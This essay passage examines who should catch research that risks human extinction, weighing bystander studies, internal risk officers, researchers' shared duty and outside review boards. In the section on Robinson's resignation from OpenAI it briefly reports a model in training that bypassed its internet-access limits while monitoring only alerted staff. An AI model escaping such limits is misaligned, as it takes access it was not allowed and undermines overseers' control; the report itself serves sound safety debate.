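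The table gives the chance that one particular student would help, but the victim needed only one helper. If each of n listeners reports with probability P, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. That chance comes to about 85% by the time the voice cut out, whether there were one, two or five listeners. Having more listeners mostly delayed help. After 45 seconds, a lone listener would have helped about half the time, while nobody in a group of five would have helped. So the experiment is better evidence that groups raise a worry late than that they never raise it, though a late warning may be no use if the research can't be undone.

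Later studies found smaller effects, or looked at whether anyone helped the victim. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, which is usually considered a small to medium effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous situations and when the bystanders knew each other. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues) examined street-camera footage of 219 public arguments and fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander stepped in 91% of the time, and the odds of someone stepping in rose by about 10% with each extra bystander.

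A flaw in a safety calculation is harder to recognise than a street fight, though. When Darley and Latané asked students after the seizure experiment what had crossed their minds, 26 of 65 said they hadn't known exactly what was happening, and 20 had suspected a fake. A junior researcher who gets a frightening result faces similar doubt, because the most likely explanation is a mistake in the calculation. The seizure experiment is therefore a better model of the laboratory than the street-camera footage. But colleagues know each other and can talk, which the students could not do.

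Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019), in *The voice bystander effect*, found that employees were less willing to tell management about a problem when they thought their colleagues knew about it too. According to Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), the team surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, then ran experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. The result held after allowing for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would do any good. Hussain and colleagues argue that the effect is most likely when an employee's colleagues get on well with their managers, because those colleagues could easily raise the problem themselves. Many friendly research institutes seem to fit that description. But the company survey could only show a correlation, one of the experiments used an imagined scenario,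 and the problems were ordinary office ones.

I think this is reasonable evidence that shared worries go unreported in organisations, but it doesn't show that appointing an officer would solve the problem. The students in the seizure experiment could already tell the assistant, yet of the 13 who thought four others were listening, nine had not done so by the time the voice cut out. An officer who waits in an office for visitors would be in the assistant's position, and to do better would have to go round the laboratories and ask people about their worries.

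### The problem of many hands

A related difficulty, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named "the problem of many hands", arises after something has gone wrong. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, pointed out that when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. Each can say that somebody else would have done it if they hadn't. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that if this excuse works for one person, it works for everyone, and then nobody is responsible.

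Thompson accepts that even when every individual is blamed as much as they deserve, the total blame often falls well short of the harm. Thompson therefore proposes that an organisation appoint particular people in advance to watch for faults in how it is set up, and to correct them or recommend corrections. If those people neglect that duty, "we will know whom to blame", even when a disaster has many causes. Thompson says this requires new posts, with "more hands" and more precisely defined responsibilities, rather than just an extra duty in existing staff's job descriptions.

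This could work even for extinction risk, because an employer can dismiss an officer for failing to look for dangers long before any disaster happens. However, Thompson's overseers would watch the organisation more than its experiments. At Brookhaven, they might have noticed that nobody was required to tell the government when a safety report changed, but they might not have known anything about strangelets.

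### Who bears the harm

A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among the about 8 billion people alive, but only 0.001 among the staff of an institute with 1,000 employees. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that kills one technician also amounts to 0.001 expected deaths, so an institute that cared only about its own people would try no harder to prevent extinction than to prevent the fire.

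Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. Research institutes do care about outsiders, and courts can make them pay for some of the harm they do to their neighbours. But almost all the harm from extinction would fall outside the organisation, and no courts would remain to award damages. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) quote the policy researcher Jason Matheny, who wrote in 2007 that extinction risks are "market failures" because an individual who pays to reduce them gets "no perceptible benefit".

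Critch and Krueger also distinguish safety from existential safety, which means preventing human extinction. Some methods developed for ordinary safety, such as keeping a driverless car on the road, may also help to prevent extinction. Others may work on today's AI systems but fail on more powerful ones, which would give people a false sense of security. Problems not currently counted as safety, such as fairness and accountability, could also become matters of survival if AI systems gained enough influence over the world. A company's safety department could therefore do its ordinary job well without addressing the risk of extinction.

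Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he expected companies to make their products cope with changing conditions, because customers would not buy them otherwise. He also expected them to get AI systems to do what a single customer wants, because that is very profitable. They would probably develop better tools for understanding what happens inside AI systems once engineers needed those tools to build the next product. But he expected companies to neglect work that is "both hard and not profitable", especially getting AI systems with different owners to cooperate. He compared this to pollution, where people keep driving to work because each driver saves time and the harm is spread across everyone.

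AI companies have since published frontier safety frameworks, so they do spend something on catastrophic risk. Some of that spending may be a response to public pressure, but a company that cared only about direct losses would probably spend less. The incentive argument is strongest as a claim that organisations do too little about the risk, rather than nothing.

This argument is much weaker as a case for putting the officer inside the organisation. The failures that worry Critch most happen between companies or between countries, and an officer at one company has no power over the others. Critch hoped that people who care about extinction would get into institutions with the power to govern AI worldwide. An employer with too little reason to prevent extinction also has too little reason to hire a good officer or listen to one. If the argument is right, most organisations will need pressure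 from a funder or a government before they create the post. Banks have the longest record on whether posts created under pressure do any good.

### Seeing the plan before the result

Brookhaven's reviewers started work when the collider was nearly ready to run, so a serious objection would have meant delaying or abandoning an expensive machine. An officer inside the organisation can raise the same objection while the experiment is still a proposal and the scientists can change it quickly.

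Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, makes a similar case for auditors inside AI companies. Several developers have promised to pause work on a model if their safety measures are not good enough for what it can do. A pause would be expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the measures are good enough. Internal auditors could check whether the company was keeping its promise by sitting in on meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents, which outsiders would mostly find difficult.

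Schuett also wants the auditors to be trusted by worried staff. Suppose an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for saying so. The engineer could go to the auditors, who don't answer to the research lead and can take the matter to the board. The information would also stay inside the company, which matters if publishing it could help somebody do harm.

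But the people who designed and built RHIC had all seen the plans, and access alone did not produce a timely review. A post would add an obligation to use that access. However, an early warning does not always need a post. Biologists warned about mirror bacteria years before anyone could build one, because several of them hoped to do that kind of work themselves and were close to the research, without any official duty to check it.

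Closeness can also make an officer less independent. Thompson notes that overseers often learn the most from colleagues who have become friends over the years, and that "knowing more may require depending more." Schuett similarly admits that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, even when the auditors report to the board on paper. An officer who hears about every experiment early may also be friends with the people who want to run it. I don't think this defeats the argument from access, but it means an organisation can't have as much of both access and independence as it would like.

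### Getting better at the job

During the war, officials in Washington kept asking the Manhattan Project's scientists whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, apparently because nobody in Washington kept track of the answer. A permanent officer would have kept a file listing the assumptions behind each safety argument, so that somebody could reopen a case when an assumption turned out to be wrong. When Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument for Brookhaven's collider in 2005, the original committee had long since finished its work. An officer could have checked which conclusions depended on the flawed step.

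A permanent officer would also learn how the organisation behaves. Thompson says overseers need to recognise patterns that have not caused trouble yet but probably will, and that they learn to do this largely by working inside the organisation. Experts visiting for a week, for instance, would have trouble telling a laboratory that always describes its precautions accurately from one that writes them up after the work has started.

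This case is plausible, but it rests on a few stories and some common sense. People usually get better at a job by learning from their mistakes, but nobody would survive to learn from allowing an experiment that killed everyone. An officer would have to learn from smaller things, such as near misses or forecasts of what a new model would be able to do. Experience can also go out of date. Schuett warns that methods for auditing the most advanced AI did not yet exist and might quickly become obsolete once they did, and that few people knew both AI and auditing.

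Officers would also get different amounts of practice. An officer at a large AI company might assess several new models a year. An officer at a medium-sized university might go ten years without seeing a proposal that could plausibly threaten humanity, and would hardly become an expert with so little practice. For organisations like that, the argument from skill favours an office shared between many laboratories over one officer in each.

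### Proposals for such a post

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside recommended in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that AI companies employ a chief risk officer, as financial companies already did. They also recommended an internal audit team that reports to the board.

According to Schuett, the chief risk officer tells the board how much risk the company is taking, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report. For example, the auditor might say that the officer's method of estimating risk is flawed. Judging by public information, Schuett thought none of the leading AI developers had either post at the time. Schuett concedes that auditors would annoy people and slow things down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing its GPT-4 model in 2023, and auditors who found faults in that work might have added weeks or months.

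A survey from the same year suggests that many specialists liked both ideas. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The term means companies trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Fifty-one experts replied, about half of them from such companies.

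| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Assess a powerful model's risks before deploying it | 1.9 |
| Have a chief risk officer, "a senior executive who is responsible for risk management" | 1.4 |
| Have an internal audit team, independent of senior management, that reports directly to the board | 1.3 |
| Notify other labs before deploying a powerful model | 0.4 |
| Average of all 50 statements | 1.4 |

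The experts supported a chief risk officer about as much as they supported the average item on the list, and an audit team very slightly less. That isn't a strong endorsement, because they agreed with nearly everything, and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed any disagreement. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording made agreement easier, and acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresented people they already knew. Some of the experts may also have known little about corporate risk management, since a quarter answered "I don't know" when asked whether labs should adopt a standard framework for it. The statements about the risk officer and the audit team didn't mention extinction or specify whether the officer could stop anything.

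*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes something closer to an extinction-risk officer. It describes a single large project to build AGI, with a team whose job is to estimate how much catastrophic risk the project poses. The team would make a new estimate at each major stage of a model's development, including before staff start using the model internally, and would forecast the risk several stages ahead. A separate team would audit the project's safety methods, and the paper suggests considering a "Special Inspector General" with enough technical expertise to do that auditing.

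By 2025, the EU's code of practice also accepted a separate executive who monitors risk as one way for AI developers to comply. These plans are all for organisations that build AI, which have one board and do one kind of research. A university could not simply copy them, because it does hundreds of kinds of research and its senior managers may know very little about most of them.

### Would everyone else stop caring?

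The obvious objection is that a named officer would cause the problem the post is meant to solve, because a researcher who notices something odd might assume the officer has already seen it, or that worrying about it is now the officer's job.

Darley and Latané tested something like this in one version of the seizure experiment, where the student thought the only other listener was a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital's emergency wards. All five students in this version reported the seizure before the voice cut out, which is more than we would expect if people leave emergencies to whoever is best qualified. But five is a tiny number, and nobody had put the premedical student in charge. People could well be more tempted to leave things to an officer, who would be in charge.

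Ordinary safety rules deal with this by giving people different duties. At the University of Michigan, everyone in a laboratory must report a danger, even though an assistant vice president settles disputes about stopping work. Similarly, scientists could be required to report worries to an extinction-risk officer, who would have to investigate them and write down the answers. The officer could also ask each member of a research group separately about the worst thing the experiment might do. Hussain and colleagues explain the silence in their studies by people leaving the matter to colleagues who know just as much, and a direct question would make that harder.

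The objection is stronger if the officer has to approve experiments. Scientists may tell the officer less in order to get a signature, and once they have it, they may feel that the danger is no longer their concern. An officer who can question or halt an experiment, but never certifies that it is safe, gives them less of an excuse to feel this way.

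## The case for making it every researcher's duty

Scientists make most of the choices in a proposal before an officer reads it, and they will be present if something odd happens during the work. This is the basic reason for giving the duty to every researcher, through training, professional norms and daily laboratory practice. On this view, a separate officer is at most a backup, and having one may give scientists a reason to stop looking for danger themselves.

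### Choices that only the scientist sees

The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists must weigh the consequences of being wrong. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) discusses a study in which researchers fed rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, and examined their livers for tumours. Some slides were hard to read, and pathologists who later looked at the same slides counted different numbers of tumours. Calling a doubtful slide cancerous risks a false alarm and needless regulation, while calling it harmless risks exposing people to a poison. Looking harder at the slide won't settle which mistake is worse, and an officer who saw only the final count wouldn't know that a pathologist had faced that choice.

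The trade-off is easy to write down. Let p be the probability that an experiment is dangerous, given the evidence. Let D be the harm from wrongly calling it safe, and F the harm from wrongly calling it dangerous. Calling it safe does less expected harm only if

pD < (1 − p)F.

If D is a million times as large as F, p has to be below about one in a million. When D is human extinction and F is a delayed experiment, the ratio is far larger, and the evidence a journal requires may not be nearly enough.

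In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), Douglas argues that scientists must do this kind of weighing themselves if they want to keep their freedom to run their own research. Everyone else has a duty not to be reckless, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, or negligent, which means missing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Douglas denies that knowledge is valuable enough to justify every possible harm, so its value doesn't exempt scientists from that duty. Scientists could hand the duty to somebody else, but they would lose much of their freedom, because that person would have to follow the work closely and intervene as it went along.

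This is a good argument against an officer who does the scientists' moral thinking for them, but a weaker one against an officer who asks questions and leaves the scientists responsible for their answers. Negligence is also an awkward standard for an unprecedented danger, because it depends on what competent colleagues would have foreseen. The experts who reviewed Brookhaven's collider all missed the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom later found, so by that standard probably none of them was negligent.

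### Sundaram's wider idea of governance

Lalitha Sundaram's *Existential Risk and Science Governance* treats governance as everything that shapes and steers a technology, including what students learn and what colleagues disapprove of. It rejects the choice people often imagine between leaving scientists alone and having an authority forbid dangerous work. Rules usually take effect at the end of a process, while training and habits can affect which experiments people think of proposing.

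One of Sundaram's cases is the Asilomar conference, though she notes that its agenda left out biological warfare. Another is the AI research community, whose members have written open letters, founded research centres and produced a list of 23 principles at a 2017 meeting, also at Asilomar.

Her most surprising case is do-it-yourself biology, which people practise in community laboratories outside universities and companies. Sundaram interviewed some of these amateurs, who have a reputation for being ungoverned, and found that they had made many rules for themselves in addition to national safety laws. Many of the laboratories require members to accept a code of ethics. Some interview applicants, or make people work in pairs or groups so that others can see what they are doing. In 2020, laboratory leaders and safety experts published a shared biosafety handbook. Members also help to run the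 laboratories, so they have a strong interest in avoiding a scandal.

Interviews like these can show what rules people have and how they talk about them, but not how many accidents the rules prevent. Somebody who works alone in a garage may never encounter the rules. The laboratories also have biosafety managers, whom members can reach in several ways, so the interviews are evidence that a good culture can exist outside a university, but not that it can exist without anyone in charge of safety.

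Sundaram suggests several ways to extend this sort of culture:

- Universities could teach extinction risk in compulsory modules designed for each science. She suspects that many researchers think of risk only as danger to themselves and their labmates.
- Professional societies could add global responsibility to their codes of ethics, which mostly cover matters such as plagiarism and the consent of research participants.
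- More working scientists could attend the expert meetings of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which tend to attract the same people every year.
- Senior scientists who are privately worried could make a joint public pledge, as members of Scientists for Global Responsibility have done on climate change.
- Scientists could be choosier about funding, or at least open about it. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, for example, gives more than £8.5 million to over 50 universities.

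The first proposal, a compulsory module, differs from most existing teaching. Physics Today reports that graduates of Cambridge's new master's course on global risk are going into finance, the civil service and think tanks, among other jobs. Daniel Holz, who runs the Chicago laboratory, wants to create "a new discipline" for existential threats. Courses like these mostly attract students who already care about the subject, whereas a compulsory module would also reach people who have never heard of it, such as some virologists.

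Early training matters because a technology is easiest to steer when people know least about its effects, a problem policy scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. At that stage, the researchers may be the only people paying attention to it.

But insiders don't always see dangers first. Sundaram observes that safety and security concerns about pathogen research have usually come from people in other fields, such as biosecurity and epidemiology. The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria, however, saw the danger in their own line of work. Whether insiders notice a danger first seems to depend on the field, and perhaps on whether they have spent years on the technique in question.

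### Do some professions owe more than others?

Holz, who believes physicists have a moral responsibility here, told Physics Today that cosmologists may also have "a unique perspective on humanity's fragility", because they are used to thinking about the size and age of the universe. That perspective might help them notice that extinction matters, but it would not help them much with checking a virology protocol.

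Some doctors say their profession has its own duty. During the Cold War, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War argued that physicians must help prevent global catastrophe, and its campaign won a Nobel Prize. In August 2025, the *AMA Journal of Ethics* devoted an issue to whether clinicians have special obligations to ensure humanity's survival, and whether these would conflict with medicine's traditional codes. Kellis (2025) argues in the opening editorial, *Existential Health Care Ethics*, that health professionals can use their moral and social authority to help society deal with global threats.

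Medical ethicists have disagreed for decades about how far their subject extends. In 1970 Van Rensselaer Potter proposed bioethics as a "science of survival" that would draw on biology and ecology. A rival school at Georgetown concentrated on clinical practice and research, and Kellis reports that most later work stayed apart from the doctors' campaigns against nuclear war. The narrower view has some merit, because a doctor's first duty is normally to the patient being treated, who might reasonably object to coming second to future generations.

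Kellis also warns doctors to be careful about whose idea of humanity's survival they adopt. Some people who study existential risk want to protect those alive today, while others hope to make room for enhanced "posthumans" who will colonise space. Kellis accuses some in the field of working on projects that perpetuate inequality, eugenics and global risk. Doctors have made that mistake before, as when the physician C. P. Blacker called during the Cold War for eugenics to produce more intelligent managers of nuclear competition.

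Most of the doctors who campaigned against nuclear weapons did not build them. They claimed a special duty because the public trusted them, and they met it by speaking out. A virologist about to grow a dangerous strain needs a different duty, which is to check the risks first and postpone the experiment if they are unclear.

### What happened when a conference required it

AI researchers have tried a version of this duty on a large scale. From 2020 the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NeurIPS), one of the largest in the field, required every submission to include a "broader impact statement" covering the work's "ethical aspects and future societal consequences" (quoted in Sundaram's chapter). The chapter calls this an important step towards self-governance, but acknowledges that the pressures on researchers make it difficult.

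Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a sample of the statements. These covered subjects such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and differed in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all the papers at the 2020 conference and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion.

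After one year the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, which asks, among other things, whether the paper discusses possible harm to society. By 2025 the organisers rejected any paper without the checklist, but authors could still answer "no" or "not applicable" to the question about harm if they gave a short justification.

A conference can get thousands of researchers to write about the consequences of their work, which is more than most fields have managed, but that doesn't mean it changed what they did. Researchers wrote the statement when they submitted the paper, usually after they had finished the research, and a paragraph about privacy was enough to comply. A fairer test of shared duty would ask for the statement before the experiment, though someone would still have to read it.

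### Robinson's complaint about OpenAI

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, which is its frontier safety framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. In October 2026 he published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in *The Atlantic*. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He objected most to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appear.

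The Chinese outlet 爱范儿 gives a fuller account in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Robinson agreed with earlier leavers that the companies were careless, but thought the problem went deeper than particular rules or missing laws. In his view, Silicon Valley succeeds through extreme confidence, but dangerous technology needs humility. He argued that fixing things after they break guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the models become more capable. He gave the example of a model in training that bypassed its limits on internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, as its designers had intended.

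Robinson wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants, so that no single human mistake could lead to disaster. He called for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). 爱范儿 reports that in three and a half years at OpenAI, he never met a colleague who had worked on safety in aviation or nuclear power, or on risk control in finance.

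OpenAI told Reuters that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Some sceptical online commenters suggested that people who resign for reasons of conscience should disclose how much company stock they own. A defender replied that people without money don't dare to speak, and that a rich person's warning isn't false just because they could afford to give it.

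The essay gives the culture argument some support, since Robinson had written the rules himself and still thought they weren't enough. But he doesn't propose trusting every researcher to be careful. Nuclear plants have layers of safeguards because careful people make mistakes, and the experts he thought OpenAI lacked are safety professionals.

### Who enforces a duty that everyone has?

If the duty belongs to every researcher, there may be nobody to enforce it. The bystander experiments suggest that people are slower to act when others could, and researchers also have their careers to think about. Sundaram acknowledges that a doctoral student in the natural sciences depends on a supervisor for money, equipment and ideas, and that the supervisor is thinking about promotion, grants and research fashions. A student who tells that supervisor that the group's main project may be too dangerous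 to run could lose a great deal, and probably nobody will ever find out if the student keeps quiet.

Sundaram proposes that universities commit themselves to ethics and responsibility, so that students can bypass a supervisor who refuses to engage. That seems right, but the students would then need someone to go to who has some power over the supervisor, and a university that provides such a person has created something close to an officer.

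Defenders of shared duty can reply that an officer in a bad culture fails too. Two years before Robinson left, Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Both had safety jobs with real duties, and both left unhappy about the culture. Still, they are two people from one company, and people who resign are likely to be more critical than those who stay. Their complaints also don't show whether OpenAI would have been less careful without them.

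### How to tell which view is right

The two views lead to different predictions. Suppose several laboratories have similar cultures, judging by anonymous staff surveys, and half of them appoint an officer. If culture is what matters, the appointment should make little difference to how early people raise worries or how often those worries change a plan. If the post matters, people in the laboratories with officers should raise worries earlier, and those worries should change plans more often, even where staff were already conscientious.

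A better test than counting reports alone would be to give each laboratory a realistic proposal with a serious flaw hidden in it, and record who notices, how soon, and whom they tell. A rise in reports could mean either that the work has become more dangerous or that scientists have become more honest. If the scientists miss the flaw, they need better training or an outside expert. If they notice it but keep quiet, they need someone safe to tell and an employer that protects them. If they report it and the director carries on anyway, neither more training nor an officer who can only give advice would have stopped the experiment.

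## The case for giving the decision to outsiders

If a laboratory's director can overrule everyone in the building, only somebody outside it can stop an experiment the director wants to run. Supporters of outside control think this check matters even when the director is careful and honest. The laboratory's staff are badly placed to judge how much risk is acceptable, because the laboratory gets the discovery while everybody on Earth shares the risk.

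Adrian Kent complained that the people in charge of Brookhaven's collider chose which scientists to consult, and that those scientists applied whatever standard of risk they personally found reasonable. Neither the public's representatives nor professional risk managers had helped to set that standard. Kent wanted people to agree on the highest acceptable risk before anyone had a particular experiment to defend. Researchers would then find out well before a risky experiment whether they could show that it met the limit, and experts with no stake in the experiment would join the debate.

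The proposal separates two questions that Brookhaven's reviewers had answered together: how likely a collider is to make a strangelet, and how large a chance of extinction the public should accept. Physicists know far more than anyone else about the first question but have no special authority on the second.

Agreeing on a limit would be hard. Several people who helped make policy at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed an "asteroid test", which would allow an experiment if it added less extinction risk than large asteroids pose, roughly one in a billion per year. The main bound from Dar and colleagues, two in a billion per year, would have narrowly failed this test. Kent's impression was that many thoughtful people found this sort of test reasonable, while many equally thoughtful people found it irrational. Kent sided with the critics, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people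 a year could not excuse itself by saying that nearly everyone alive will die within 120 years anyway, so the killings hardly change the total.

Kent's companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, adds that somebody has to "play devil's advocate" and search for flaws in the safety case. Scientists often drop an idea that has at best a 1% chance of being right, which is a sensible way to choose research topics but dangerous when even a one-in-a-million chance of error matters.

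Experts with no stake may be scarce, because most people who can follow a safety argument about heavy-ion collisions have worked for, or taken money from, the institutions that run the experiments. Even Kent, who criticised CERN's physicists, thanks CERN for financial support in his paper.

### Courts that never reached the physics

The law professor Eric Johnson points out in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) that US law leaves government agencies, rather than outsiders such as judges, to decide whether the risks of their own experiments are acceptable, even when the research might kill millions of people or destroy the planet. His examples include NASA's use of plutonium and the Brookhaven collider.

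Walter Wagner, whose letter to *Scientific American* had started the argument over that collider, also went to court. In March 2008 he and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt US participation in CERN's Large Hadron Collider until someone had reviewed its safety again. The judge dismissed the case in September, about two weeks after CERN sent the first beams round the collider, ruling that the United States had paid too small a share of the cost for its environmental law to apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, ruling that Wagner's fear was too speculative to give him the right to sue and that the US government did not control CERN. The European Court of Human Rights had already refused an emergency request to stop the collider, and Germany's constitutional court rejected a complaint in 2010.

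None of these courts tried to settle the physics. The plaintiffs were almost certainly wrong about the danger, so this did no harm. But the courts would have rejected a correct warning on the same grounds, because a fear of human extinction stays speculative until it is too late for a lawsuit to help.

In *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, Johnson (2021) suggests that judges could examine how reviewers reached a safety assessment, rather than decide the physics themselves. They would look for conflicts of interest, institutional pressure and untested assumptions. Brookhaven's review would have done badly on this test, because all four reviewers had grants from the department that funded the collider, they reported when it was nearly ready to run, and their bounds depended on assumptions about how strangelets form. A judge could notice these problems without understanding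 strangelets, and order a new review.

Johnson's test shows how far to trust an assessment, not whether the experiment is dangerous. Almost any assessment of new physics relies on something untested, so a judge who banned every experiment whose assessment failed the test would ban many harmless ones. Ordering a second review would be more sensible. But a court can't act until someone outside hears about the experiment and sues.

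### Posner's review board

In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, suggested that Congress consider a law creating a federal board to review all research projects in certain fields and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. The board could stop work at laboratories across the country without waiting for a lawsuit, and its members could build expertise that no judge would get from one case. The 2026 US policy on dangerous biology goes a little way towards this by directing agencies to set up a single independent review body.

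Such a board's decision would depend heavily on the rule it applied, so two equally independent boards could reach opposite decisions from the same physics. Posner favoured weighing costs against benefits, and for the sake of argument put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, or $100,000 for each of the 6 billion people then alive. If Brookhaven's collider had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of killing everyone, its expected cost would be $60 million a year. Dar and colleagues' upper bound on the risk was much lower, and at that bound the expected cost would be only $1.2 million a year, which a board might well think worth paying for a major physics programme. But that bound is two million times higher than the limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year that Kent derived from nuclear waste rules. A board that used Kent's limit and relied on the bound alone would have had to refuse permission.

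Someone would also have to decide which fields the board covered. Legislators drawing up a list in 2004 would probably have included particle physics and dangerous viruses, but not mirror bacteria.

### A chief risk officer for the government

The philosopher Toby Ord, who had helped to write the 2008 paper on flawed safety arguments, wanted the UK government to put one senior official in charge of extreme risks. In evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, Ord, in *Three lines of defence*, proposed the following arrangement:

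| Line | Who | Job | Yearly running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Eight units inside government departments, with two to six civil servants each | Manage the risks day to day | £2.08 million |
| Second | A deputy national security adviser, with an office of 11 including the adviser | Answer for whether departments manage their risks properly | £1.00 million |
| Third | An institute with a staff of 13, legally outside government | Audit and advise | £1.02 million |

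Another £4.14 million a year would pay for the first changes the adviser wanted. Ord justified the money by citing a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, mostly from AI and engineered pandemics, though he called these figures rough personal estimates. The adviser was to be independent of politics but also have strong, vocal support from politicians, which is hard to sustain.

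Ord thought the existing system needed checking, and one of his annexes gives a good example of why. Shortly before Covid-19, the government's National Risk Register estimated that "emerging infectious diseases" could cause up to 100 deaths. This supports Ord's complaint, but it also shows the risk of relying on a central body, whose serious errors can affect a whole country.

In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Future Proof*, which Ord wrote with Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther. It kept the three lines but made the official in the middle a chief risk officer. A House of Lords committee backed a government chief risk officer that December. The government's Resilience Framework of December 2022 only partly followed these proposals, providing for a head of resilience and an annual statement to Parliament on the risks of civil emergencies.

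Ord's adviser would oversee departments and would not read laboratories' proposals. The plan included a three-person unit inside UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, to produce and commission studies of extreme risks, but vetting the other research UKRI funds was not part of the unit's job. A government risk officer could perhaps set the kind of limit Kent wanted, but somebody closer to the laboratories would still have to find the experiments that might exceed it.

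### Two committees on cooling the planet

Scientists who study geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate) have tried outside review of individual experiments. Their small outdoor tests could not plausibly kill everyone, but the technology might one day affect every country, so the scientists also face the question of who may agree to a risk on other people's behalf.

SCoPEx, a Harvard project, would have released particles from a high-altitude balloon to study how they behave in the stratosphere, where they might reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. In 2019 Harvard set up an outside committee to advise on whether the experiment could proceed and under what conditions, but the committee could not forbid anything. DSG's *Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) Advisory Committee Final Report*, a page from a non-profit whose founder sat on the committee, says the remit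 covered the quality of the science, the risks, how well the team managed them, and whom the team should consult.

The team planned a first flight over Kiruna in northern Sweden for June 2021 to test the equipment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous peoples of the region, objected. The committee recommended suspending test flights until it could base its advice on "a robust and inclusive public engagement in Sweden", as Fountain and Flavelle (2021) reported in the New York Times. The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, which ran the launch site, then called off the flight "in agreement with Harvard", according to its statement quoted in the Harvard Crimson.

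The committee expected a delay until 2022, according to AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021), but Harvard cancelled the whole experiment in March 2024. Scientific American quoted Frank Keutsch, the lead researcher, as telling reporters it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues".

The corporation could refuse because it controlled the launch site. The committee's advice may have made refusing easier, but the corporation had also consulted other experts and was under pressure from the Saami Council, so it is hard to say how much the advice mattered. The committee objected that nobody had properly asked the Swedish public, not that a balloon without particles was dangerous. The committee's members later argued in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*, published in *Science*, that standard or centralised rules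 can reduce such tensions if they exist in advance. Harvard's committee had to develop its rules for the experiment it was reviewing.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, wrote down more of its procedure in advance. Its £56.8 million climate-cooling programme has had an oversight committee since late 2024. According to ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance*, the effects of an outdoor experiment must fade within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and nobody may release toxic materials. The scientists consult local people and obtain an independent environmental and legal assessment. The committee then reviews the plan and can recommend approval, ask for changes, or recommend refusal if a revised plan is still inadequate.

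ARIA's chief executive makes the final decision and answers to Parliament for it. Before an experiment begins, ARIA publishes the committee's advice and the chief executive's reply, with reasons for any disagreement. Committee members may also criticise the decision publicly. These rules give the committee some influence without a veto, because a chief executive who ignored a serious warning would have to explain why in public.

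In a letter of 9 December 2025, ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approving a plan to thicken Arctic sea ice with seawater at two places in Canada, on the condition that ARIA confirmed the team had followed all relevant laws, including on Indigenous rights, and that the team kept consulting local communities. Nine days later the chief executive, Ilan Gur, approved the funding in a letter titled *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025). Gur required an independent assessment of whether the plans complied with the law. But if the assessor found them unacceptable, ARIA's own programme team would review the experiments, and Gur did not promise to stop them in the meantime.

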